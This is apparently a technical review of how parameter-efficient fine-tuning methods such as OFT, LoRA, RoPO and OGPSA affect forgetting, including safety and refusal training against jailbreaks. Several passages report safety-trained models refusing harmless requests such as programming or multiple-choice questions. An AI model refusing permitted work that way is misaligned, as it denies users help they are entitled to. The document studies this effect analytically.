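Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation was 0.97 across RoBERTa models trained with different learning rates and durations, and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in every matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 LoRA, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Weakening original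 channels of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. These results suggest that much of the forgetting was unnecessary for what the model had learned.

In the same experiments, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions at high learning rates and forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also did worse than full fine-tuning when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. Pandey found the opposite with four tasks, but used a low learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues also merged each finished LoRA into the weights before starting the next.

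Intruder dimensions cannot explain why full fine-tuning forgets, since it produces hardly any. They are also no use for judging OFT, because they are found by comparing output directions, which an exact OFT rotation does not change. A model trained with OFT would therefore show none, however large the rotation.

### OFT in PEFT-Arena

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, PEFT-Arena, added OFT to the comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained one set of models on 50,000 worked mathematics problems and another on 23,000 medical questions with reasoning. Three competition-style tests measured progress in mathematics, and eleven measured it in medicine. The general score averages results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; Natural Questions, which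 tests factual knowledge; and BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

To compare methods fairly, Huang and colleagues grouped them by how many parameters they train. On Qwen, they grouped OFT with blocks of 32 (17.6 million parameters) with LoRA of rank 8 (20.2 million), and OFT with blocks of 64 (35.7 million) with LoRA of rank 16 (40.4 million). The table gives the changes from the original Qwen model after SFT, in percentage points. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting with every method they tried.

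| Method on Qwen2.5-7B | Trained numbers (millions) | Mathematics | General score after mathematics | Medicine | General score after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,610 | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| OFT, blocks of 16 | 8.5 | +7.03 | −4.39 | −0.19 | −1.88 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 | +10.93 | −11.00 | +3.11 | −7.86 |
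| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 | +12.47 | −9.99 | +6.04 | −10.08 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 | +7.03 | −5.31 | +0.76 | −10.55 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | +9.57 | −12.06 | +1.51 | −12.11 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | +10.07 | −8.76 | +3.12 | −11.47 |

With about 20 million trained parameters, OFT learned more mathematics than LoRA and lost a third as much general ability, but the two methods lost almost the same amount with about 40 million. The widely quoted result, a gain of 11.63 points with a loss of 2.60, is the best in the table and not typical of OFT.

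Comparing models that learned equally well is fairer. OFT with blocks of 16 and LoRA of rank 4 both gained 7.03 points in mathematics, but OFT lost 0.9 points less in general ability. In medicine, OFT with blocks of 64 and LoRA of rank 32 gained almost exactly the same amount, and OFT lost 3.6 points less. MiSS, a LoRA variant with 89 million trained parameters, reached the same mathematics score as OFT with blocks of 32, but it lost 14.20 points in general ability while OFT lost 2.60.

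KeepLoRA, a subspace projection that keeps updates away from the strongest directions of the original weights, also caused little forgetting on Qwen. After training on mathematics, it had gained 5.23 points and lost 3.22, a trade-off close to that of OFT with blocks of 16. Protecting chosen directions may therefore work about as well as rotation when only a modest gain is needed. On Llama, however, KeepLoRA failed, and the mathematics score fell from 27.8 to 15.2.

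Llama's results were weaker throughout. OFT with blocks of 32 raised Llama's mathematics score from 27.8 to 30.6 but cut its general score from 53.0 to 40.7. LoRA of rank 8 lowered both, to 24.1 and 36.6. OFT was clearly better than LoRA here, but it still lost about 12 points of general ability. Full fine-tuning scored 33.9 in mathematics and 39.8 in general ability, beating OFT with blocks of 64 or 128 on both. IA³, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals, beat OFT with blocks of 16 on both. After medical training, OFT with blocks of 32 scored slightly lower on medicine than the original Llama, and its general score again fell by about 12 points.

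Huang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. The general score also varies without any training. Their detailed results list the unmodified Llama model twice, with general scores of 53.03 and 56.76, and most of the difference comes from the reasoning puzzles. That difference is larger than the entire drop in OFT's best run on Qwen.

Zeju Qiu, Weiyang Liu and others who wrote the paper also developed OFT. They have published their code and settings, so others can repeat the comparison. But the benchmark has no safety tests, so it cannot show whether OFT preserves a model's refusals.

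### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format?

Much of the forgetting on Qwen shows up in one test, Natural Questions. After mathematics training, OFT's general score was 8.4 points lower with blocks of 64 than with blocks of 32. About 87% of that difference came from Natural Questions, where the score fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. Scores on the reasoning puzzles barely changed. On six further tests, the model with blocks of 64 did slightly better, averaging 60.8 against 60.0.

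LoRA's results on Natural Questions are just as erratic. After mathematics training it scored 19.4% at rank 4, 16.7% at rank 8, 3.8% at rank 16 and 13.8% at rank 32. A change in how the model answers seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, since it would be strange for a model to lose nearly all its facts at rank 16 but keep half of them at rank 32. Training taught these models to write solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, but the general tests gave them a context of only 1,024. A model that reasons at length before answering may run out of context or put the answer where the scoring program doesn't find it.

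Results on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, suggest the same conclusion. After medical training, the fully fine-tuned Qwen and OFT with blocks of 32 both scored 29%, barely better than guessing, while VeRA, a LoRA variant that trains only 1.4 million numbers, scored 58%. Yet the fully fine-tuned model's score on medical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, rose from 53% to 64%. Failing to give answers in the expected form is a simpler explanation for the 29% scores than forgetting every subject except medicine, though both are possible.

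OFT's best run beat rank-8 LoRA by 5.2 points on the general score. Almost all of that gain came from instruction following and Natural Questions, while the reasoning puzzles contributed only 0.2 points. Part of what OFT preserved may therefore be the original model's dispositions, meaning its habits of answering. Keeping them is useful to a developer who only wants to improve the model's mathematics.

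The tests that Biderman and colleagues used largely avoid this difficulty because they take the model's choice from the probabilities it gives to the listed options, without requiring it to write anything. Nobody has yet published a comparison of OFT and LoRA that combines this scoring with PEFT-Arena's matched training.

### Measuring distortion in a layer's outputs

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of forgetting inside the models. They ran the same general-test questions through the original and fine-tuned models and recorded the outputs of particular layers, called activations. Each output is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space, and a set of questions gives a cloud of points. Suppose that in the original model's cloud, a question about cats is near one about dogs and far from one about tax law. Rotating the whole cloud preserves those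 distances, but moving the cat question next to the tax question changes them in a way no rotation can undo.

The Procrustes residual measures the second kind of change. If X₀ holds the original activations and X₁ the new ones, both centred on zero, it is

d = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, over all R with RᵀR = I.

In words, one rotates the new cloud to fit the old one as closely as possible and measures what is left over. A residual of zero means the two clouds have exactly the same shape. The second measure, linear centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among the points:

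CKA = ‖X₀ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₀ᵀX₀‖ ‖X₁ᵀX₁‖).

CKA is 1 when the patterns match, even if one cloud is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

Huang and colleagues examined eight places across two layers, and OFT distorted the clouds least at all of them. At the output of one layer's feed-forward block, OFT's average Procrustes residual was 0.13, compared with 0.18 for LoRA, 0.16 for full fine-tuning and 0.44 for PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest channels of the original weights. Across 20 fine-tuned models, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with the residual and −0.76 with CKA.

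The OFT constraint does not guarantee this result. OFT rotates a layer's inputs, and the frozen matrix then stretches some directions more than others, so the outputs need not keep their shape. That makes the finding more interesting, but the correlation is based on few models and depends partly on one extreme case, PiSSA, which has by far the largest distortion and the most forgetting. Distortion does not predict the order of forgetting among the ordinary methods, since LoRA distorted the outputs more than full fine-tuning did but caused slightly less forgetting. The sample also makes OFT look better, because its OFT models lost 7.8 points on average, against 11.2 in a larger set that Huang and colleagues used for another measurement.

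That other measurement was of how far each update moves a layer's outputs on general questions, regardless of the shape of that movement. At the one matrix examined, OFT moved the outputs about two and a half times as far as LoRA or full fine-tuning did, yet it forgot less than either. How far a layer's outputs move is therefore a poor guide to forgetting when comparing different methods.

### Turning the rotation back

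Within one method, the size of the change matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues took finished models and weakened their updates without any further training, which they call rewinding. For LoRA this means multiplying the added matrix by a number α between 0 and 1. Doing the same to an OFT update would leave a matrix that is no longer a rotation, so they shrink the skew-symmetric matrix Q from which OFT computes the rotation:

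R(α) = (I + √α Q)(I − √α Q)⁻¹.

The strength of a rotation is measured here by 1 − cos θ, which for small angles grows with the square of θ, so multiplying the strength by α multiplies a small angle by about √α. At α = 0.3, each small angle shrinks to about 55% of its trained size.

On Qwen, OFT's best run scored 46.9 in mathematics and 44.4 in general ability. With the rotation weakened to α = 0.3, it scored 45.8 and 48.6. This kept 90% of the gain in mathematics and put general ability above the original model's 47.0, so most of what the model had learned did not require forgetting. Stopping training earlier would not have given the same result, because the models saved during training had a worse trade-off between the two scores.

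Differences of a point or two are weak evidence of a real effect, because shrinking the angles by only 5% lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, while shrinking them by 16% raised it by 0.5. Picking the best α after seeing the test scores also makes rewinding look better than it would be in practice.

A variant called MinScale avoids the second problem. OFT had rotated the later layers much more than the early ones, so MinScale reduces every layer's update to the strength of the weakest, without searching for a good setting. It raised OFT's best run to 47.8 in mathematics and 46.9 in general ability. It also raised LoRA of rank 8 from 42.5 to 44.9 in mathematics and from 39.2 to 43.1 in general ability. OFT's lead over LoRA in general ability therefore fell from 5.2 points to 3.8, which shows that part of LoRA's apparent disadvantage came from updates that were too strong.

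### The same method without the rotation

PEFT-Arena cannot show whether rotation helps, because OFT differs from LoRA in several ways. A control experiment in *ETHER* isolates the effect of rotation. Like OFT, it multiplies the weights by trained blocks that start from the identity, but it lets the blocks take any values. The hyperspherical energy changed during training, which confirms that the constraint was gone.

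*ETHER* compares OFT with an unconstrained version on two tasks using Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the first, the generator learned to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, in new scenes. OFT scored 0.652 for resemblance to the subject and 0.241 for agreement with the written prompt, while the unconstrained version scored 0.648 and 0.245. In the second task, the generator had to follow a map marking which regions should be sky, road and so on. The two versions followed the map about equally well, and the unconstrained one did slightly better on a measure of realism. Their results differed at high learning rates, but both worked best at the same learning rate.

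These tests show that the generator can learn the new task and still draw realistic, varied pictures without the constraint. They hardly measure forgetting. Agreement with the prompt reflects some retained ability, since a generator that could no longer draw snow would do badly when asked for the dog in snow. But nobody compared either version with the original model on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The control therefore undermines the claim that OFT needs the constraint to train well, and leaves open whether the constraint protects what the model had already learned.

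*ETHER* did not run this control on a language model, but it fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on instructions with its own method, ETHER+, which limits how far the multiplying matrix can move from the identity but does not keep it a rotation. ETHER+ scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 42.9% for OFT and 41.8% for the original model. Keeping the angles fixed was evidently not necessary to preserve general knowledge here. But OFT and LoRA also scored higher than the original model, so there was no forgetting for the constraint to prevent.

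Zhao and colleagues' experiment with restoring exact orthogonality is still the closest thing to a controlled test of the orthogonality constraint on a language model. Its results favour the constraint but do not isolate its effect.

### Constraint, size of change or learning rate?

Differences in learning rate and strength of training explain much of the disagreement about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues made LoRA forget either less or more than full fine-tuning by changing only the learning rate, with little effect on accuracy on the new task. The claim that LoRA forgets less therefore depends on the training settings and isn't a general rule.

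The same doubt applies to OFT's lead in PEFT-Arena. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every method except full fine-tuning, which used 0.00005. The 0.0002 rate is within the range that Biderman and colleagues found best for LoRA, so it isn't obviously unfair. But the same rate affects each method differently, because OFT updates the entries of Q while LoRA updates its two thin matrices. PiSSA scored 0.67% in mathematics on Llama, which looks more like the result of a badly chosen learning rate than a true measure of the method. LoRA might forget less at a lower rate with little loss in mathematics, as the MinScale result suggests, and OFT might also improve.

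Forgetting must also depend on where the change goes, as well as its size, because OFT moved the outputs of the layer examined further than LoRA did and still forgot less. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for this. Its method estimates how sharply the model's error on general text would rise if each LoRA weight changed, then penalises changes to the sensitive weights during training and leaves the others fairly free. On a Llama model trained in mathematics, this method, which doesn't fix any angles, balanced learning and forgetting better than methods that use activations or singular vectors to choose what to protect.

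OFT probably forgets somewhat less than LoRA for the same amount learned, at least on Qwen. Pairs of OFT and LoRA models with equal gains suggest an advantage of one to four points. Some of that may come from answer format, and some might disappear with tuning. The evidence that rotation causes the advantage is weak.

A fairly small experiment could answer much of the question. Researchers would train Qwen with LoRA, OFT and OFT's unconstrained counterpart, using five learning rates for each method and three random seeds for each rate. They would measure general knowledge from the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answer options. Huang and colleagues put a typical LoRA run on a 7-billion-weight model at about 100 GPU-hours, including the tests. If the other methods need about the same time, all 45 runs would take a little over three weeks on a machine with eight GPUs, like theirs.

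## Training preferences and refusals under a weight constraint

The models in PEFT-Arena learned mathematics or medicine, but developers often fine-tune a model to change its dispositions. Researchers have trained models to prefer certain kinds of answer, or to refuse dangerous requests, while limiting how the weights can change. One of their methods, RoPO, uses rotation. The others use LoRA or a projection, so their results are only indirect evidence about OFT.

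### RoPO: preference training by rotation

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, by Yang, Jia and colleagues, starts from a weakness of DPO. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. The preferred answer's probability cannot rise above 1, but the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability can fall without limit, so training can keep suppressing rejected answers long after the model has learned the preference. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured DPO runs with an extra term that kept the preferred answers likely, and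 found that more than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. Yang and colleagues argue that suppressing rejected answers also suppresses their harmless features, such as the end-of-text token, and so makes the model long-winded and repetitive.

They suspected that the angles between neurons were involved. In a pilot experiment, they ran ordinary DPO with several values of β and summed the absolute changes in hyperspherical energy across layers. The total change was larger at lower values of β. Energy rose in the middle and upper layers, which suggests that neurons there had moved closer together.

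This is weak evidence that the angles matter. A low β lets all the weights move further, so almost any measure of change would rise. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting energy. A layer of 4,096 neurons pointing in random directions has an energy of nearly 12 million, so a change of 1,000 would be less than 0.01% of it.

Changes that small are normal even without a constraint. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared OFT, LoRA and four other methods on mathematics, programming and image generation. Every method, including LoRA, changed the energy of the trained matrices by less than 0.01% on average, and preserving the energy more closely did not reliably predict less forgetting. Unlike PEFT-Arena, they tuned the learning rate for each method and generally used three random seeds, and they found LoRA the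 most consistent at limiting forgetting. That weakens the case for OFT's lead in PEFT-Arena. The small energy changes also make RoPO's rationale doubtful, because holding the energy constant can hardly explain an advantage over LoRA if LoRA barely changes it. But they did not train dispositions, and DPO may disturb the angles more than training on mathematics does.

RoPO runs DPO on a rotation and a set of length factors. With neurons as columns, the new matrix is

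W = R W₀ M,

where M is diagonal and holds one trainable factor for each neuron. As in Qiu and colleagues' rescaled OFT, only the angles and the energy stay fixed. Some software sold as plain OFT does the same. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, versions 0.14 and 0.15 of the Hugging Face library gave OFT a free scale for each neuron.

The rotation R is a product of four sparse matrices, each of which rotates neighbouring pairs of entries. For a layer with n neurons of d entries each, RoPO trains 2(d − 1) angles and n length factors. Yang and colleagues apply it only to the query and value matrices, so it trains about 690,000 numbers in Llama-3-8B, or 0.0086% of the model's parameters. On a square matrix, a rank-16 LoRA trains more than ten times as many numbers as RoPO. This design can't express every rotation, although Yang and colleagues say it can, because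 after four such steps each entry of a neuron depends on at most eight of the 4,096 original entries. RoPO is therefore a much tighter limit than allowing any rotation, and this may account for some of its effects.

### RoPO's preference scores

Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to follow instructions, then ran preference training on a public set of ranked answers. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. Because such judges favour long answers, the researchers multiplied each win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the model's own. The table gives these adjusted win rates in percent.

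| Training method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all weights | 10.19 | 14.71 | 14.78 | 10.75 | 15.35 | 20.86 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 16 | 10.01 | 11.63 | 17.71 | 10.04 | 16.50 | 13.40 |
| RoPO | 13.03 | 15.85 | 22.84 | 11.38 | 18.63 | 26.20 |
| RoPO without length factors | 9.66 | 12.74 | 13.28 | 8.57 | 14.51 | 16.28 |
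| RoPO, rotating on the other side | 10.38 | 12.69 | 18.10 | 9.89 | 15.18 | 26.11 |

RoPO leads on all six tests, but its lead over ordinary DPO depends on the length adjustment. If we undo the adjustment by multiplying each score by the average answer length, ordinary DPO beats RoPO on all three Mistral tests and one of the three Llama tests, by up to about 6%. RoPO still beats LoRA on every test. However, the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the rate in PEFT-Arena, so the LoRA models may have learned too little. MT-Bench, where RoPO's lead is largest, has only 80 questions.

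RoPO limited long-windedness. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's answers averaged 790 in length before preference training, 1,347 after ordinary DPO and 1,038 after RoPO. RoPO's answers also had more varied wording than those of the model before preference training, while most other methods reduced variety. But LoRA kept the average length to 983, and Yang and colleagues describe the variety of its wording as comparable to RoPO's. A tight limit on weight change seems to prevent much of the long-windedness and loss of variety, whether or not it fixes the angles.

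The variants in the last two rows show what RoPO's parts contribute. Without the length factors, the method is a strict rotation. Its average score falls by more than five points, and it does worse than rank-16 LoRA on four of the six tests. Keeping the neurons' lengths fixed clearly hurts performance here, although removing the factors also removes about a quarter of the trainable numbers. Nobody tested the length factors alone, so we don't know how much of RoPO's success depends on the rotation.

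The version that rotates on the other side, and so does not keep the angles fixed, trains as many parameters as RoPO but scores 2.5 points lower on average, though only 0.09 lower on MT-Bench with Llama. This is the paper's best evidence that fixed angles help, but it only covers how well the models learned the preference. Yang and colleagues did not test what these variants retained.

### Forgetting after preference training

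Yang and colleagues measured forgetting by training Llama-3-8B on eight tests of common sense, then on general instructions and preferences, and then testing it again. One of the eight tests, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions. IPO and R-DPO are variants of DPO that change the loss but don't constrain the weights.

| Later training | Average on eight tests (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 74.22 |
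| SFT only | 57.90 | 55.11 |
| DPO on all weights | 83.84 | 72.97 |
| IPO | 85.09 | 74.92 |
| R-DPO | 70.35 | 25.27 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 16 | 84.97 | 74.43 |
| RoPO | 85.43 | 74.50 |

RoPO's lead over LoRA is less than half a point, and about three-quarters of it comes from two of the eight tests. LoRA lost only 0.07 points from the starting score, so there was almost no loss for the rotation to prevent. IPO, trained without any limit on the weights, lost nothing.

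R-DPO scores 25% on BoolQ, half of what guessing would achieve, so missing knowledge cannot explain the result. Yang and colleagues looked at some of the failed responses and found that the models wrote out the content of an option when the test required its label, or apologised and said they did not know. They attribute this to forgetting the task's format and to poorer understanding of the questions, and suggest that RoPO does well because it keeps the knowledge held in the angles. Their examples, however, point to format errors and a new habit of declining to answer.

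The SFT row supports the same reading. Yang and colleagues describe preference training as coming after SFT, but their description also allows that each preference method started directly from the commonsense model. If preference training came after SFT, models that had dropped to 57.90% returned to about 85% after training on data that was not about these tests, so the knowledge must still have been there after SFT. If each method started from the commonsense model, there was no recovery, and the table shows only that SFT disturbed the answers much more than most preference methods did. In either case, the results don't show that rotation preserved knowledge that LoRA would have lost.

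Yuan's experiment shows how to distinguish a change in answer format from a loss of ability. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by DPO, using a rank-8 LoRA in a quarter of its layers, and tested it on three financial-filing tasks with eight random seeds. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details from a filing appeared to fall to 61.6%. Most of the errors were formatting differences, such as "Item 1" for "1", and accuracy was 98.8% when the scoring accepted both. On another task, sorting queries into five categories, accuracy fell by 30 points even with the tolerant scoring. Some of those errors were invalid labels, but the number of valid but incorrect labels also rose steadily. Training 0.034% of a model's parameters with a LoRA can therefore still damage its ability to do a task, and careful scoring is needed to identify which task is affected.

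### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Refusal training can also make a model worse at other things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this loss the safety tax. It is a particular concern for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because reasoning training often weakens refusals and developers then have to restore them.

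Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to keep safety training from weakening a model's reasoning by limiting the rank of the weight change. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests, each paired with a one-line thought and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten. After every pass, they measured safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

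Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning clearly reduced reasoning scores, while LoRA kept them close to the original, with small drops in programming for the 14-billion-parameter model and in mathematics for the 8-billion-parameter model. Rank-1 LoRA did as well as or better than higher ranks. Changing a single matrix in each feed-forward block was enough, and the middle layers mattered most. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over many directions. The stable rank of its updates, a count of directions that gives weak ones little weight, was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

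The comparison is probably too harsh on full fine-tuning. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, although Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Some of the tax was also a change in disposition, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer programming questions. Standard testing software hides these refusals by starting the model's answer with a line that introduces a Python script, which in effect forces it to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the line because it also stopped the other models from reasoning first. Their scores therefore measure what the model does when a user asks for code, and a low score doesn't mean the model can no longer program.

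### Rank and the ability to be kept

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a simplified model in which a single matrix has learned a base task (reasoning) and then learns a new one (refusing). The two tasks use inputs in perpendicular directions, apart from some faint noise. Let C be the error of a matrix that always outputs zero. They prove that full fine-tuning, trained until it stops improving, fits the new task perfectly but leaves an error of at least C on the base task. For LoRA of rank r, if the new task needs k directions and r is at least k, the error on the base task is at most about

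C (r − k) / D, where D = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The σs are the singular values of the base task's matrix, from largest to smallest. D is the matrix's stable rank, so it is large when the ability draws on many directions about equally. Suppose refusal needs one direction and LoRA has rank 8. The error is then at most 7% of C if D is 100, but could reach 70% if D is 10.

Noise causes the damage in this model. The refusal data contain faint noise along the directions that the base task uses. This noise does not help predict a refusal, so the best solution sets the corresponding weights to zero. Full fine-tuning does this for the whole base task. LoRA first uses its rank to learn the refusal, and each spare unit of rank then erases the strongest remaining component of the base task.

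The theorem assumes that training runs to the end. When the new task's signal is much stronger than its noise, the matrix learns to refuse long before the noise erases anything, so stopping early would preserve performance on the base task under full fine-tuning too. The result also doesn't carry over to OFT, although an OFT update usually has high rank. A rotation keeps the singular values, so it can turn a component away from the inputs that depend on it but cannot erase it.

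The theory implies that LoRA should work badly when the ability to be kept has a low D. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-following model, and LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so uses fewer directions. But they did not measure D for either ability, and this model was far smaller than the others. Larger instruction-following models don't fit the explanation well.

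### Decoupling Safety: larger updates, smaller losses

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to refuse, using about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on that data plus 12,000 general examples. The table gives their SFT results. The jailbreak column shows the percentage of prompts in WildJailbreak, a separate test, that got an unsafe answer.

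| Model and training | Jailbreaks (%) | Conversation (out of 10) | MMLU (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
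| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

LoRA lost little on Qwen and Llama and somewhat more on Mistral. Llama gives the fairest comparison, because LoRA and full fine-tuning both brought its unsafe answers close to zero. On the other two models, full fine-tuning also produced more refusals than LoRA, so part of its extra damage may come from training the model more strongly to refuse.

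Llama's MMLU score of 9.34% after full fine-tuning is the clearest sign in these studies that training can change a model's disposition without erasing its knowledge. Guessing would give about 25%, but Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, and they found in the outputs that these models often refused harmless requests. The same Llama model scored 66.3% on a programming test, compared with 68.6% originally. With DPO on all weights, Llama fell to 11.83% on MMLU but kept its mathematics score of 45.8%. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would be unlikely to keep its other abilities so well. Training on the mixed data raised Llama's MMLU score nearly nine points above the original, probably because it improved the formatting of answers, since 12,000 general examples could hardly teach that much across 57 subjects.

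In most layers, the overall size of the weight change was larger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so a small update cannot explain why LoRA did less damage. The learning rates were 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, in line with the ratio Biderman and colleagues recommend. Despite its larger weight changes, LoRA shifted the model's internal signals less on ordinary requests, though it shifted them more on jailbreaks.

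Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the weight updates. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix and measured the closest match. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the closest match was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in its own subspace, where it cannot interfere with the model's other abilities.

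Random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would also give closest matches of about 0.06, so LoRA may not have found a special subspace for safety. Its changes may just have little overlap with the original matrix's strongest directions, while those from full fine-tuning overlap more. The argument that perpendicular subspaces cannot interfere also requires that the original matrix not use the directions LoRA uses. A full-rank matrix uses every direction, and the test covered only eight of thousands.

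Independent work supports the idea that the strongest directions matter. Li and colleagues took models fine-tuned with six methods, including OFT, and restored the original weights in different groups of channels. For every method, restoring the strongest channels reduced forgetting the most. Shuttleworth and colleagues, however, found that LoRA forgets more when it adds strong new channels unlike the existing ones. The two findings are compatible if a change in an unfamiliar direction is harmless while weak and becomes harmful as it grows.

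Refusal may also be easier to add than other behaviour. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples, and both reduced Llama's general scores more than the safety LoRA did. When they added jailbreak types to the safety training in three rounds, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

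### OGPSA: removing the conflicting part of each step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, train all the weights but restrict the direction of each step. A gradient lists how much a model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, and training moves the weights against it. Their method, OGPSA, computes a gradient g for the safety data and two more for abilities worth keeping, from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It then uses

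g′ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two reference gradients. A sufficiently small step along g′ leaves the error on both reference sets almost unchanged. The reference gradients go out of date as the weights move, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in SFT and every five in DPO.

OGPSA therefore removes only two directions from a space with billions of dimensions. OPLoRA protects up to 128 directions in every matrix, chosen by how strongly the layer amplifies them, whereas OGPSA chooses its directions by their effect on the model's answers. The table shows results after SFT followed by DPO. Safety measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests how well the model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better.

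| Model and training | Safety | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.59 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.87 | 0.28 | 69.00 | 43.25 |
| LoRA | 99.93 | 0.07 | 61.21 | 16.82 |
| OGPSA | 94.48 | 3.28 | 70.00 | 57.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.53 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 0.00 | 64.79 | 29.39 |
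| OGPSA | 97.14 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 |

OGPSA's clearest benefit is in following instructions, where it recovered most of what full fine-tuning had lost. The two methods' MMLU scores are nearly the same, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead on Qwen. OGPSA therefore mostly protected how the model responds rather than its knowledge. The SimpleQA scores may also reflect how the model responds, since a model that has learned to decline will also decline obscure questions, but Sun and colleagues did not count how often the models tried to answer.

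The headline figure makes the benefit of OGPSA look larger than it is. It averages the percentage change from the original model over ten tests, and on Llama it rises from 19.74% with full fine-tuning to 32.98% with OGPSA. SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole difference, because the original model scored only 1.90 on it, which makes the gap between 0.28 with full fine-tuning and 3.28 with OGPSA huge in percentage terms. Without SimpleQA, full fine-tuning would have a slightly higher average because of its larger gains in refusing.

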